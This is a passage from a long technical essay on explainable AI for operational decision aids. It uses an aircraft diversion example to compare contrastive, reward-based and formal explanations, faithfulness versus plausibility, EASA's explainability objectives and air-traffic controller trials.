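The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanations (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion words it that way. The coefficients of the statistical model imply roughly these percentages for a typical participant and route:

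| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

The second row matters more because it covers the routes that participants should have rejected. Without an explanation, they did slightly worse than chance on these routes. This is understandable, since they could work out the cost of the robot's route but had to find a lower-cost one on their own on a crowded map.

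Participants didn't notice that these cases were harder. Their confidence was almost the same whether or not the robot shared their priorities (a difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, p = 0.89). The explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points overall. When the priorities differed, about a quarter of the participants who saw explanations were still wrong, and the explanations probably made them more confident in their wrong answers.

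This is better evidence than a rise in trust or belief, because each judgement had a correct answer and the explanations helped people both to accept good routes and to reject bad ones. But the price lists made the task unusually simple, because participants who saw an alternative could add up its cost and compare the totals. Pilots have no agreed way to weigh a minute of delay against a metre of runway. The robot's figures were also reliable, so participants only had to detect wrong priorities. If the rain sensor at A were faulty, these explanations would fail in the same way as model reconciliation.

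### Filtering written reasons by the foil

Some systems contain reasons that programmers wrote in words. For example, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program built from goals, plans for reaching them and conditions for using each plan. These form a tree in which some branches are steps the agent must complete and others are alternatives from which it picks one.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or pay for good coffee at a shop. The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Asked why it picked up its own card, it has six reasons:

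- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two of the six reasons remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The program narrows the list by finding the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate. Everything above that point applies equally to both actions, so it can't explain the choice between them. This rules out the goal of getting kitchen coffee, Ann's absence and the price at the shop. The program also drops the conditions for earlier steps, on the assumption that anyone surprised by one of them would have asked about it.

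When the question doesn't include a foil, the program identifies every action the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any reason that would explain the choice over at least one of them. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much the filter shortens explanations in general. Once full explanations grew past about 10 reasons, the length of the typical filtered explanation stayed roughly constant.

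If programmers had written the diversion aid as a tree, its reasons for turning towards B might include the leak, the goal of landing soon, the length of A's runway and a preference for B over C. If the operator asked "Why not A?", the filter would remove the leak and the goal of landing soon, since both airports serve that goal. It would keep the length of A's runway and the preference for B over C, because it removes reasons higher up the tree but keeps those about every alternative at the point of choice.

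### When no explanation did better than a full one

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online and analysed the answers of 104 of them. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, one received explanations filtered by a foil, and one was told only what the system did.

People trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.04) more with filtered explanations than with full ones. Median ratings on a five-point scale were about 3.5 to 3.7 with filtered explanations, 3.0 to 3.2 with full ones, and 3.3 to 3.5 with none. Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation (p = 0.010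 and 0.012). Winikoff suggests that explanations may lower confidence when they are too long or complicated.

When people saw both versions, they preferred the shorter one in two situations, preferred the full one in two others and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The situations where they preferred the full version show how filtering can go wrong. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the filtered explanation was that it had a spatula. That answers "Why didn't you flip it by tossing it in the air?", but someone wondering why the robot had flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was cooked, and the filter had removed that. In the other, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The filtered explanation was that it couldn't charge yet because it wasn't at the station. It left out the low battery, which most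 people would consider the reason.

Other results are weaker. Filtered explanations made people feel they understood the system better in only one situation out of six, with a p-value of 0.04. If the explanations made no difference, six tests would still produce at least one result like that about a quarter of the time.

All of the systems' actions were sensible, so this experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people refuse a bad action. Lower confidence was a drawback here because the systems deserved confidence. If the drone had been flying the wrong way, a list of reasons that lowered people's confidence in it would have been useful.

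### Which methods suit a learned policy

A learned policy is the rule a trained system uses to pick an action in each situation, usually stored in a neural network. It may have no list of goals and no planner, which limits the methods available for computing why an option was rejected.

| Method | What it needs | What the operator gets | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | A reward divided into meaningful types | The points gained and lost on each goal | Badly trained values, or goals that hide the relevant fact |
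| Trade-off explanation | An explicit model, goals with weights and a planner | Alternatives, with gains and losses in real units | Poor choice of measures, or a model that is wrong about the world |
| Filtering by the foil | A hand-written tree of goals, plans and conditions | The few reasons that separate two actions | The wrong foil, or a tree with a missing reason |

Reward decomposition is the natural choice for a policy that learned from rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe a version for systems that choose actions by comparing their values. Many newer systems are actor-critic systems, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to a broad class of these. Both versions require designers to separate the goals before training.

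If a controller was trained on a single combined reward, a simulator can sometimes be used afterwards to calculate the reward for each goal. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it reports each goal separately. A second model checks the new code, and a third suggests corrections if it fails. The program then runs the trained policy forward in the simulator and adds up the rewards by goal and by when they arrive. Kim and colleagues applied this to a controller that regulates the water levels in four connected tanks. Users can also ask what would have happened if the controller had behaved more cautiously or followed a simple rule that they supply. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the program matched 96.7% of questions to the right kind of explanation.

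Splitting the value afterwards with a simulation shows what is likely to happen if the policy carries on, rather than the estimates behind its choice, which may be mistaken. The war-game program's own reward bars showed predicted damage to its allies, although after training it almost never attacked them. Bars calculated from a simulation would have shown little damage to allies and hidden the error. For a crew deciding where to land, though, a good forecast of each flight may be more useful than the aid's own estimates.

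That forecast can describe a future situation instead of a number of points. Among methods that explain an action by its expected outcome, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 that describe future situations and 10 that describe future rewards. If the forecast is "The aircraft stops 200 metres beyond the end of the runway", the crew can check it against what they know about A.

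Trade-off explanations don't carry over directly to a learned policy, which can't solve its problem again with an extra constraint. Designers could train further policies that give more weight to speed or safety and compare their choices with the original's, but only well before the flight. With just three airports to choose from, it would be easier to have a program list the airports that beat B on speed, pick the one with the best total and present it with its gains and losses. This requires the aid to have a separate value for each goal. The crew would then get much the same sentence about A, provided the aid could also supply the distances and times behind its values.

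A tree of goals can't be recovered from a neural network in the same way. Winikoff suggests watching what a system does in different situations, building a graph of its behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to the system. Other researchers have already done this for plain "why" questions. An observer who saw the diversion aid avoid short runways in the rain might reasonably conclude that its goal is for the aircraft to stop safely. But the aid could equally have learned to prefer airports near big hospitals. Those airports also tend to have long runways, so its past recommendations might look the same.

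Systems that learned by copying people are the hardest to explain with these methods. The diversion aid learned partly from records of past diversions, which contain crews' decisions but no scores for safety, delay or fuel. If it recommends B because crews in similar situations usually went there, there is no reward to divide among those goals. A separate program could still score both airports on each goal, but the scores might not reflect why the aid recommended B.

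## How explaining a decision differs from explaining the model

Who is asking partly determines whether an explanation has to reflect what actually produced a recommendation. The crew want to know whether to fly to B, while an engineer who certifies the aid wants to know how the model behaves, including in situations that haven't come up yet. The engineer may need a proof about the model, which can be of little use to the crew.

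### What a formal explanation proves

Formal explanations, which are proved statements about a model's output, come in two main types. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines both and treats the model as a function κ that takes a list of values, one for each input feature, and returns an output. Suppose the actual input is *v* and the output is *c*.

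An abductive explanation is a set of features *S* such that

κ(*x*) = *c* for every input *x* that matches *v* on *S*

and removing any feature from *S* would break this guarantee. As long as these features keep their values, the output stays the same whatever the others do. A formal contrastive explanation is a set *T* such that

κ(*x*) ≠ *c* for at least one input *x* that differs from *v* only on *T*

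and, again, *T* contains no feature it could do without. Changing these features can alter the output even if everything else stays the same.

Both sets are "smallest" only in that they contain no superfluous features. A different set with fewer features may exist. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a set with no superfluous features "minimal" and one with the fewest possible features "minimum".

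A small model separate from the diversion shows how this works. Suppose a program recommends shutting down a pump if the pump is hot (x₁), or if it is both vibrating (x₂) and losing pressure (x₃):

shut down = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

All three facts are true, so the program recommends a shutdown. This is what it would recommend if some of them were false:

| Facts that become false | Recommendation |
|---|---|
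| x₁ only | Shut down |
| x₂ only | Shut down |
| x₃ only | Shut down |
| x₂ and x₃ | Shut down |
| x₁ and x₂ | Keep running |
| x₁ and x₃ | Keep running |
| All three | Keep running |

The abductive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Heat guarantees a shutdown by itself, and so do vibration and falling pressure together. The set {x₁, x₂} also guarantees it, but x₂ is unnecessary. The contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, because no single change is enough to keep the pump running.

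The two lists determine each other. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this from a known result about contradictory sets of logical formulas, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to earlier work on diagnosing faults.

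The pump example shows why this holds. If an abductive explanation shared no feature with {x₁, x₂}, both of those facts could change. Changing them keeps the pump running, so the guarantee would fail. Conversely, fixing a set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation blocks every way of changing the output. Fixing x₁ blocks both ways, while fixing x₂ and x₃ blocks one way each. It follows that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022).

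According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the contrastive sets first and combining them is often faster than searching directly for the abductive explanation with the fewest features.

### What the pump's operator still doesn't know

The operator can tell from the formal explanations that no single false reading could have caused the recommendation. If the thermometer were broken and the pump were cool, the program would still recommend a shutdown.

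The formula for shutting down the pump leaves out what would happen if it kept running. The pump might seize within five minutes or last until the end of the shift. The formula also leaves out the goals. A shutdown protects the pump but may cut off the water that cools something more important, and the formula doesn't show whether anyone considered that.

The operator also cannot tell whether the rule is a good one. If the programmer had set the threshold for "hot" at 30°C, heat would still guarantee a shutdown, and the proof would still be valid. A learned model raises the same problem, because nobody chose its thresholds.

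A formal contrastive explanation also differs from an answer to "Why B rather than A?" In its basic form, it can describe a change that leads to any other output, so for the diversion it might describe one that makes the aid recommend C. Ignatiev and colleagues define a version that targets a particular alternative, but even this shows only that some changes to the listed features would produce that alternative. For example, reducing the stopping distance at A from 2,200 metres to 1,700 would make A's runway long enough, but reducing it to 2,100 would not.

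To close this gap, Ignatiev and colleagues propose conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which give the new values and list the facts that must stay the same. For example, an operator could use the explanation that if the pump were neither hot nor vibrating, the program would keep it running at any pressure.

Standard formal explanations are also limited because they refer to exact values. They might prove that the aid rejects A when the stopping distance is 2,200 metres, but the crew would rather know that it rejects A at any distance over 2,000 metres. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends both types to ranges of values.

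### How large a model the proofs can handle

The basic method for finding an abductive explanation starts with all the features and tries to release them one at a time. After each release, a program checks whether any values of the released features could change the output. If so, the feature just released goes back into the explanation. Each check has to cover all the released features together. With the pump, releasing either x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the recommendation, but releasing both can.

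A model with a thousand inputs needs about a thousand checks. For a neural network, each check is NP-complete (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining, Fast and Slow*), so no known method is fast in every case.

Explanations with guarantees are practical to compute for small models. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, using neural networks with 7 to 60 inputs and at most 1,121 parameters. Finding a counterfactual explanation with its guarantee took 0.3 seconds on average. The counterfactual usually changed only one feature, while abductive explanations for the same networks averaged about 20. A diversion aid using a network of this size could produce a proof well within four minutes, but a crew would struggle to use a list of 20 inputs.

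For larger networks, researchers usually weaken the guarantee by letting each of the other features change only slightly, rather than take any value. Boumazouza and colleagues used this restricted version on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. Their fastest full search took 5 to 9 seconds per image. In one of the digit tests, the explanations still averaged about 225 of the image's 784 pixels. On a much deeper network for colour photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. The new method took about 32 minutes per image and showed that 476 of the 1,024 pixels could vary by less than 1% of the brightness scale without changing the answer, so more than half the image remained in the explanation.

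De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained decisions by a larger network, with about 230,000 non-linear units. Earlier work had proved that explanations contained nothing superfluous only for networks with 20 to 60 such units. Under the standard definition of an explanation, explaining one of the large network's decisions about a colour photograph took more than seven hours. The researchers cut this to under two hours by accepting that some checks would time out. Their method sorts pixels into those that provably don't matter, those where it found a change that alters the answer, and those it couldn't settle. For handwritten digits, an average of 457 of the 784 pixels remained in the explanation, and 249 of those were unsettled.

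Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the resulting explanation is too long, they restore some of the detail and try again.

These are advances, but the largest of these networks is tiny compared with a modern language model. The crew also need to know whether the aid would choose B on a dry day, which the restricted guarantee doesn't establish. Rain raised A's stopping distance by 29%, from 1,700 to 2,200 metres, and a proof that the aid would still choose B if every number moved by 5% doesn't cover a change that large.

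### Scoring the inputs or opening up the network

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. It takes much less computation than a proof and works on large models. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe two well-known methods in *Justifiability and AI*, one of which is LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behavior around one case, such as a refused loan application, and reports the coefficients as the explanation. Another applicant would get different coefficients, because the linear model approximates the original only near the case being explained.

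SHAP is based on a method from game theory for dividing a shared cost or gain. For the pump, that method can start with all three facts false and make them true one at a time. In four of the six possible orders, the recommendation switches to a shutdown when x₁ becomes true. It switches when x₂ becomes true in one order, and when x₃ does in the other. The scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

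These scores correctly show that heat matters most, but they don't show that heat alone is enough to shut the pump down. A different program that shut the pump down only when it was hot *and* either vibrating or losing pressure would have the same scores, but it would let a hot pump with no other symptoms keep running. An operator who knew only the scores couldn't tell the two programs apart.

Some faster methods look for a set of features that is enough to determine the output, but they test the set on a sample of inputs instead of proving that it is sufficient. When Bassan and colleagues compared such methods with their own, most of the sets the faster methods found were not sufficient.

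Other researchers look inside the network for groups of neurons that detect something or carry out a step in the computation. They test a group by switching it off or altering its activity. In the diversion aid, they might find a group that responds to nearby hospitals and pushes the recommendation towards B. The evidence normally comes from experiments, but work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find these groups automatically and with provable guarantees.

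| Method | Question it answers | Mainly for | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | Which inputs were enough for this output? | Certifier | The output can't change while they stay fixed, within the range covered |
| Formal contrastive explanation | Which inputs could change it? | Developer, investigator | At least one such change exists |
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute? | Developer | Usually nothing about other cases |
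| Study of internal components | How did the network compute the output? | Developer, investigator | Usually nothing beyond the tests carried out |
| Justification with a foil | Why is B better than A? | Operator | Nothing about the model, but the operator may be able to check the facts |

Europe's aviation regulator also separates what engineers need to know from what crews need to know, but the boundaries are loose. An investigator may want to know both why the aid recommended A and what information it gave the crew. A developer could use the justifications to find cases where the aid's recommendations make no sense.

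### Faithful and convincing

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what produced the decision, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces the reader.

Suppose the aid recommends airport B over airport A and explains that A's wet runway is 200 metres too short. If the aid did base its recommendation on the runway, the explanation is faithful, and the crew will probably find it plausible. If the aid instead chose B because it had learned to prefer airports near large hospitals, the same explanation would be just as plausible but unfaithful. "B is near a large hospital" would then be faithful, but it wouldn't convince a crew with no sick passengers. If the aid had based its recommendation on the runway, the hospital explanation would be neither faithful nor plausible.

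Whether a reason is true is separate from whether the explanation is faithful or plausible. A's runway is too short when wet, even if the aid did not use that fact. If the aid relies on a faulty sensor that reports rain at A, an explanation that cites the rain is faithful and plausible but false.

### A frog that explains itself

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that explains moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The system writes rationales, meaning the kind of reasons a person might give for making the same moves. The rationales are meant to be plausible, and the researchers openly make no promise that they are faithful to how the system chose a move. They accept a less accurate account of the decision in return for one that is quick and easy to understand.

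To collect examples, the researchers had 60 people play a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move. The players explained each move aloud and could correct the software's transcript. This produced more than 2,000 moves with reasons. The researchers then trained a neural network to translate the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence, much as these networks translate between languages.

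Of the two versions trained, the focused one received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog and wrote short reasons, such as that the path ahead was clear. The complete version received the whole board and wrote longer reasons that seemed to reflect planning further ahead.

In the first study, 128 people watched videos of five moves. For each move they compared three rationales: a generated one, one chosen at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had picked as the best. For each rationale, they rated their confidence in the frog, how human the rationale seemed, whether it justified the move and whether it helped them understand the frog's behaviour. The generated rationales scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones.

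In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly. The complete version gave 48 of them more confidence in the frog's ability, against 15 for the focused version. Most also preferred it for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). In their comments, many took the longer rationales as evidence of planning. One wanted them in order to trace the steps that had led to a mistake.

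The rationales couldn't have served that purpose here, because the moves in the videos came from human players and there was no program whose reasoning the sentences could report. Even with a program playing, the complete version, which people preferred for diagnosing mistakes, might mislead because it was more likely to cite something that had played no part in the mistake. Ehsan and colleagues found that a program could learn to play well from a limited view around the frog, so a rationale based on the whole board could mention a truck that the program had no information about.

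The experiment shows that a trained network can write reasons people find clear and convincing, but the ratings did not measure whether those reasons helped people tell good moves from bad ones. Ehsan and colleagues expect that rationales may need more technical explanations alongside them. Language models can now write a fluent rationale for almost any decision, and researchers have begun to measure how faithful these rationales are.

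### The case for judging the reasons alone

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a system they don't understand, provided it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. They draw on a distinction from philosophy between a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. In their example, a man who thinks he may have an infection gives blood because the donation service will test it, which is easier than seeing his doctor. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to a doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

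The main analogy for explaining a decision is a court of appeal. An appeal judge assesses whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what went on in the trial judge's mind. The reasons can be sound even if the trial judge was biased or doesn't know the real cause of the decision. Similarly, doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials and long use show that it is effective.

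Understanding how a system works isn't always enough to make people trust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. People who learned how it works would rightly trust it less.

The argument is stronger for the diversion. The crew have four minutes, which might not be enough time to read a faithful account of the network. The choice between A and B depends on one fact, which they can check by radio. If the tower confirms that the runway at A is wet, A is unsafe even if the aid chose B because of a hospital, so nothing about how the aid works could make A the better choice today.

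But most of the decisions that Babic and colleagues discuss affect people such as patients waiting for a kidney, and there is usually time to review those decisions. An appeal court also normally accepts the facts that the trial court established, whereas the crew have the facts wrong, so reviewing the reasoning alone wouldn't help them. And Babic and colleagues want people, rather than software, to supply the justifications, because these involve moral judgement that they don't think anyone should hand over to a machine.

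### The case for tying reasons to the model

Almost every option has something in its favour, so a separate program that can find a good reason for whatever the aid recommends makes good and bad recommendations look alike. If the aid wrongly recommended A, the program could cite the fact that A is ten minutes closer, and the crew would find that this was true if they checked.

This is easy to express in numbers. Suppose the aid is right with probability *p*, and that its explanation convinces the crew with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. When the crew find an explanation convincing, the probability that the recommendation is right is

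*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a decision aid is right 90% of the time. If its explanations always convince the crew, 90% of the recommendations they accept will be right, so the explanations have added nothing. If the explanations instead convince the crew in 90% of the cases where the aid is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, about 96% of the accepted recommendations will be right. Faithful explanations can create this difference because they reveal when the aid made a choice for a bad reason, but they won't help if the bad reason sounds good.

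The crew will also use today's explanation to predict what the aid will do next time. If they read that it rejected A because of the runway, they will reasonably assume that it takes wet runways into account. But if the aid actually favors airports near large hospitals, it might send them to one with a short, wet runway on a later flight. The unfaithful explanation would have done no harm on the first day, but it would have led them to trust this later recommendation when they shouldn't.

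Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, whatever reasons the judge had given. They also warn that people become disillusioned when they learn that an explanation was not faithful, and that decision-makers can produce false justifications or use them to placate people. They consider a misleading story a worse justification. By that standard, "A is closer" would fail as a justification because it leaves out the runway, but the crew would have to know about the runway to see this.

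### When an operator needs both

A justification is enough for the decision at hand when it contains a fact that settles the choice and that the operator can check in time. The length of A's runway and the tower's report of rain are such facts. No single fact settles whether a risk score built from hundreds of measurements is right, so a doctor who receives one also needs some assurance about the model. Operators need the same assurance when they will rely on the system again, or when the reasons involve a trade-off, since a program can select the advantages of either side.

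Engineers can test beforehand whether the reasons on the display match what the aid responds to, without showing the crew the inside of a network. In the diversion, they would run the aid again with A's runway dry. Without the 4 penalty points for a wet runway, A would become the recommendation. The state of the runway is therefore a formal contrastive explanation by itself, and the sentence about the wet runway passes the test. If the aid still chose B with the runway dry, the crew could use the sentence to reject A in the rain, but they should know that the aid might keep them in the air for ten extra minutes on a dry day.

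This test can mislead engineers. In the pump example, heat alone was enough for the program to recommend a shutdown, but so were the other two symptoms together. If an engineer changes only the temperature, the program still recommends a shutdown, and heat appears irrelevant. Engineers therefore have to change facts in combination as well as one at a time, or search for the abductive explanations directly. They can spend hours on this before the aid goes into service.

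## When to explain, in how much detail, and what regulators ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, has different aims for explanations to engineers and explanations to operators. It describes these aims most fully in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), known as Issue 02. The paper is guidance for companies on what EASA expects to require of systems that learn from data, and is not law.

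EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI system produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. They need to understand how the system reached a result, in terms that suit their work.

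EASA lists finding errors and weak spots in the model as a need only for engineers. For operators, it lists building trust, anticipating what the system will do and understanding its decisions. A crew could do all three and still follow the aid's recommendation to use a wet runway. Objective EXP-12 is stricter because it counts an explanation as relevant only if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. Operators need to be able to make that assessment to rely on the system appropriately.

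How much a system has to explain depends on how much authority it has. At Level 1A it only helps people perceive things, for example by highlighting other aircraft, and EASA considers the existing flight-deck requirements sufficient. At Level 1B it helps people choose, for example by providing the best diversion option. Level 2 systems can also act, under the operator's full oversight. A Level 2A system follows a predefined division of tasks, while a Level 2B system shares a goal with the operator and can change the division of tasks as they work. EASA sees a need for specific explanations from Level 1B up to, but not including, Level 3B, where there is no operator.

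### What the explanation contains

EASA suggests six kinds of content that could make an explanation relevant. If the aid has the newer report and recommends B, they might look like this:

| Content | In the diversion |
|---|---|
| Goal | Land soon on a runway that is long enough for the weakened brakes |
| Background of the training | Records of past diversions and simulated flights |
| Usual way of reasoning | A's wet runway adds 4 penalty points, which puts B ahead |
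| Context | A hydraulic leak, and rain at A |
| Trade-offs | Ten more minutes in the air for 1,000 more metres of runway |
| Sources | The newer runway report |

The goal and the training background would be the same on every flight, whether or not the recommendation was right. The source is the most useful item for catching an error, because its age could show that the aid was using the old report. EASA includes sources because two pilots may be reading different weather data, and each needs to know what the other is using. But the six items are only examples, so a company could leave sources out. It could also cover all six without mentioning A, since none of them is a comparison with the option the operator had in mind.

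Objective EXP-17 says the company should ensure that the explanation is valid. EASA describes the objective in one sentence and suggests no method of compliance, although it does for most of the neighbouring objectives. "Valid" could mean true or faithful. EASA defines explainability in terms of how a system produces its results, which supports "faithful", but a manufacturer could reasonably argue for "true".

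### Before, during and after the action

Some explanation takes place before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for the understanding of a system that operators bring from training. They use it to work out the system's reasons themselves. A crew who had learned in a simulator that the aid avoids short, wet runways might see B on the display and, without reading an explanation, suspect rain at A and call the tower.

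The crew is still guessing at the aid's reason. If the aid had only the old report, it would recommend A, and the same crew might conclude that it had checked for rain and found none. Their training would then make a bad recommendation more convincing. Their knowledge can also go out of date when engineers retrain the model.

During the flight, the timing of an explanation depends on how urgent the situation is, what the operator needs and how the action affects the operation (EXP-15). EASA wants information to come *before* an action that changes the conduct of the flight. If a system can lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should know first, so that they are not startled and because the aircraft will handle differently. *During* an action, the system should explain strategic decisions with long-term effects. It can explain *afterwards* if there was no time earlier, the designers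 had a reason to delay, the operator asks, or the aim is to reinforce trust and update the operator's picture of the situation.

This scheme suits systems that act on their own. EASA's view that a real-time explanation has no benefit in a time-critical situation is sensible for an automatic manoeuvre to avoid a collision. It doesn't suit the diversion, where the crew must accept or refuse the advice before the aircraft turns. An explanation after the turn could only help with the next decision. EASA's recommendation to keep explanations concise when time is short fits the diversion better. "A's runway is wet and 200 metres too short" takes a few seconds to read, and under EXP-16 the crew could ask for more.

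Under EXP-13, the amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and how much people generally trust the system. A long explanation takes effort to absorb, and a very short one may leave the operator confused. Under EXP-14, operators should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system allows customisation. Designers could set a default, let users choose a setting in advance or have the system adapt the level to the circumstances within fixed limits.

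### Systems that argue back

EASA goes further for Level 2B systems. Under objective HF-05, a system should be able to detect when the operator's strategy is poor and give reasons for a better one. The concern is cognitive tunnelling, in which people under stress fix on one solution and stop considering others. The system should describe each alternative by its consequences, such as time, workload and distance flown, and should be able to handle a refusal. Under HF-08, it should propose alternative solutions and support its positions.

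HF-05 applies to complex situations in normal operations. HF-06 is its counterpart for abnormal operations and would cover a hydraulic leak. Under HF-06, the system should share its diagnosis, including the cause, along with a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences. It should also act on arguments from the operator. Suppose a faulty sensor led the aid to report rain at A. The crew could reply that the tower says the runway is dry, and an aid that worked this way would have to reconsider. The usual form of model reconciliation has no such step.

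This approach has two weaknesses. The system chooses which information to use in support of its position, and EASA doesn't ask it to include evidence against that position. The process in HF-05 also starts only when the system's solution differs from the operator's, so it wouldn't start if the crew and the aid both chose A based on the old report.

A Level 1B aid wouldn't have to meet these objectives. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035.

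### When controllers wanted explanations

The TAPAS project sought the views of air traffic staff. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (air traffic management), by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes three-day trials of two prototypes with operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service.

The first prototype planned traffic a day ahead. It looked for sectors (blocks of airspace) that would have too many flights and relieved them mainly by delaying departures. At each step of the simulation, it could delay each flight by up to ten more minutes. A neural network made these choices, and a simpler decision tree, trained to imitate it, supplied arguments for and against each one.

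The planners considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and they thought there was too much information. They said they wouldn't consult the step-by-step account during normal work, although it would probably be useful for training and certification. They wanted to know how a solution affected each sector, how much delay it saved and how many flights it affected. The tool explained the delay to a single flight, but the planners had to accept or refuse a whole package of measures because they couldn't implement only part of it.

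The second prototype dealt with conflicts between aircraft up to ten minutes ahead. It had no component for explaining the model. Controllers saw which aircraft were involved, how close they would come, how severe the conflict was, and a ranked list of instructions that might solve it. Even this was more than they wanted. They mostly needed the identities of the aircraft, the time to the conflict, the smallest separation, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others.

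Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if these solved the conflict, whereas in MAHALO they often adjusted safe advice. Most said that, with so little time, more information wouldn't necessarily have changed their understanding.

Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, and that they value seeing a solution's effects before deciding more than being told the reasons for it. They also found that people valued explanations during training but stopped looking into them once they understood the approach. This supports EASA's idea of latent explainability. The study is weaker evidence about what operators need to catch errors, because its findings come from questionnaires, debriefings and observation. The researchers do not report how many people took part or how often they accepted good and bad solutions.

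The researchers did include some malfunctions in runs where the system acted and the controller only monitored it. The controllers noticed every malfunction and took over, as the researchers had expected of well-trained staff. But the paper doesn't describe the faults, and a system that stops working is easier to spot than one that gives a plausible wrong answer. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills they needed to take over. The understanding they had gained in training could fade too.

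### Less detail for people who trust the system

EASA includes trust in EXP-13 because people who trust a system might accept a shorter explanation, while people who don't might ask for more. This is a plausible description of how people behave. The planners in TAPAS were content with CASA, an existing program that assigns delays without showing its workings, because it solved their problem. But people sometimes need more explanation than they would settle for, and this matters most when their trust is misplaced.

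Suppose two crews use different aids and trust them equally, so a rule based on trust would give both crews the same short explanations. One aid is right 99% of the time and the other 80%. Suppose also that crews catch 60% of an aid's errors with full explanations and 20% with short ones. Over 1,000 recommendations, the first aid makes 10 errors, and its crew would miss 4 with full explanations and 8 with short ones. The second aid makes 200 errors, and its crew would miss 80 with full explanations and 160 with short ones. Shortening the explanations would therefore add 4 missed errors for the first crew and 80 for the second.

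Short explanations can also mislead a crew who are right to trust the aid overall. A display that gives them less detail because of that trust might show only "A is closer and its runway is long enough". It could leave out the age of the report, which a crew who agree with the aid are unlikely to ask for.

There are still good reasons to keep explanations short. Reading takes attention away from flying, and a crew who have to read six items every time may stop reading them. If an aid is very reliable and its mistakes do little harm, short explanations are probably better. But this depends on reliability and stakes, which designers can measure without asking how anybody feels about the system. TAPAS didn't test shorter explanations on people whose trust was misplaced, so it can't show that basing the length of explanations on trust is safe.

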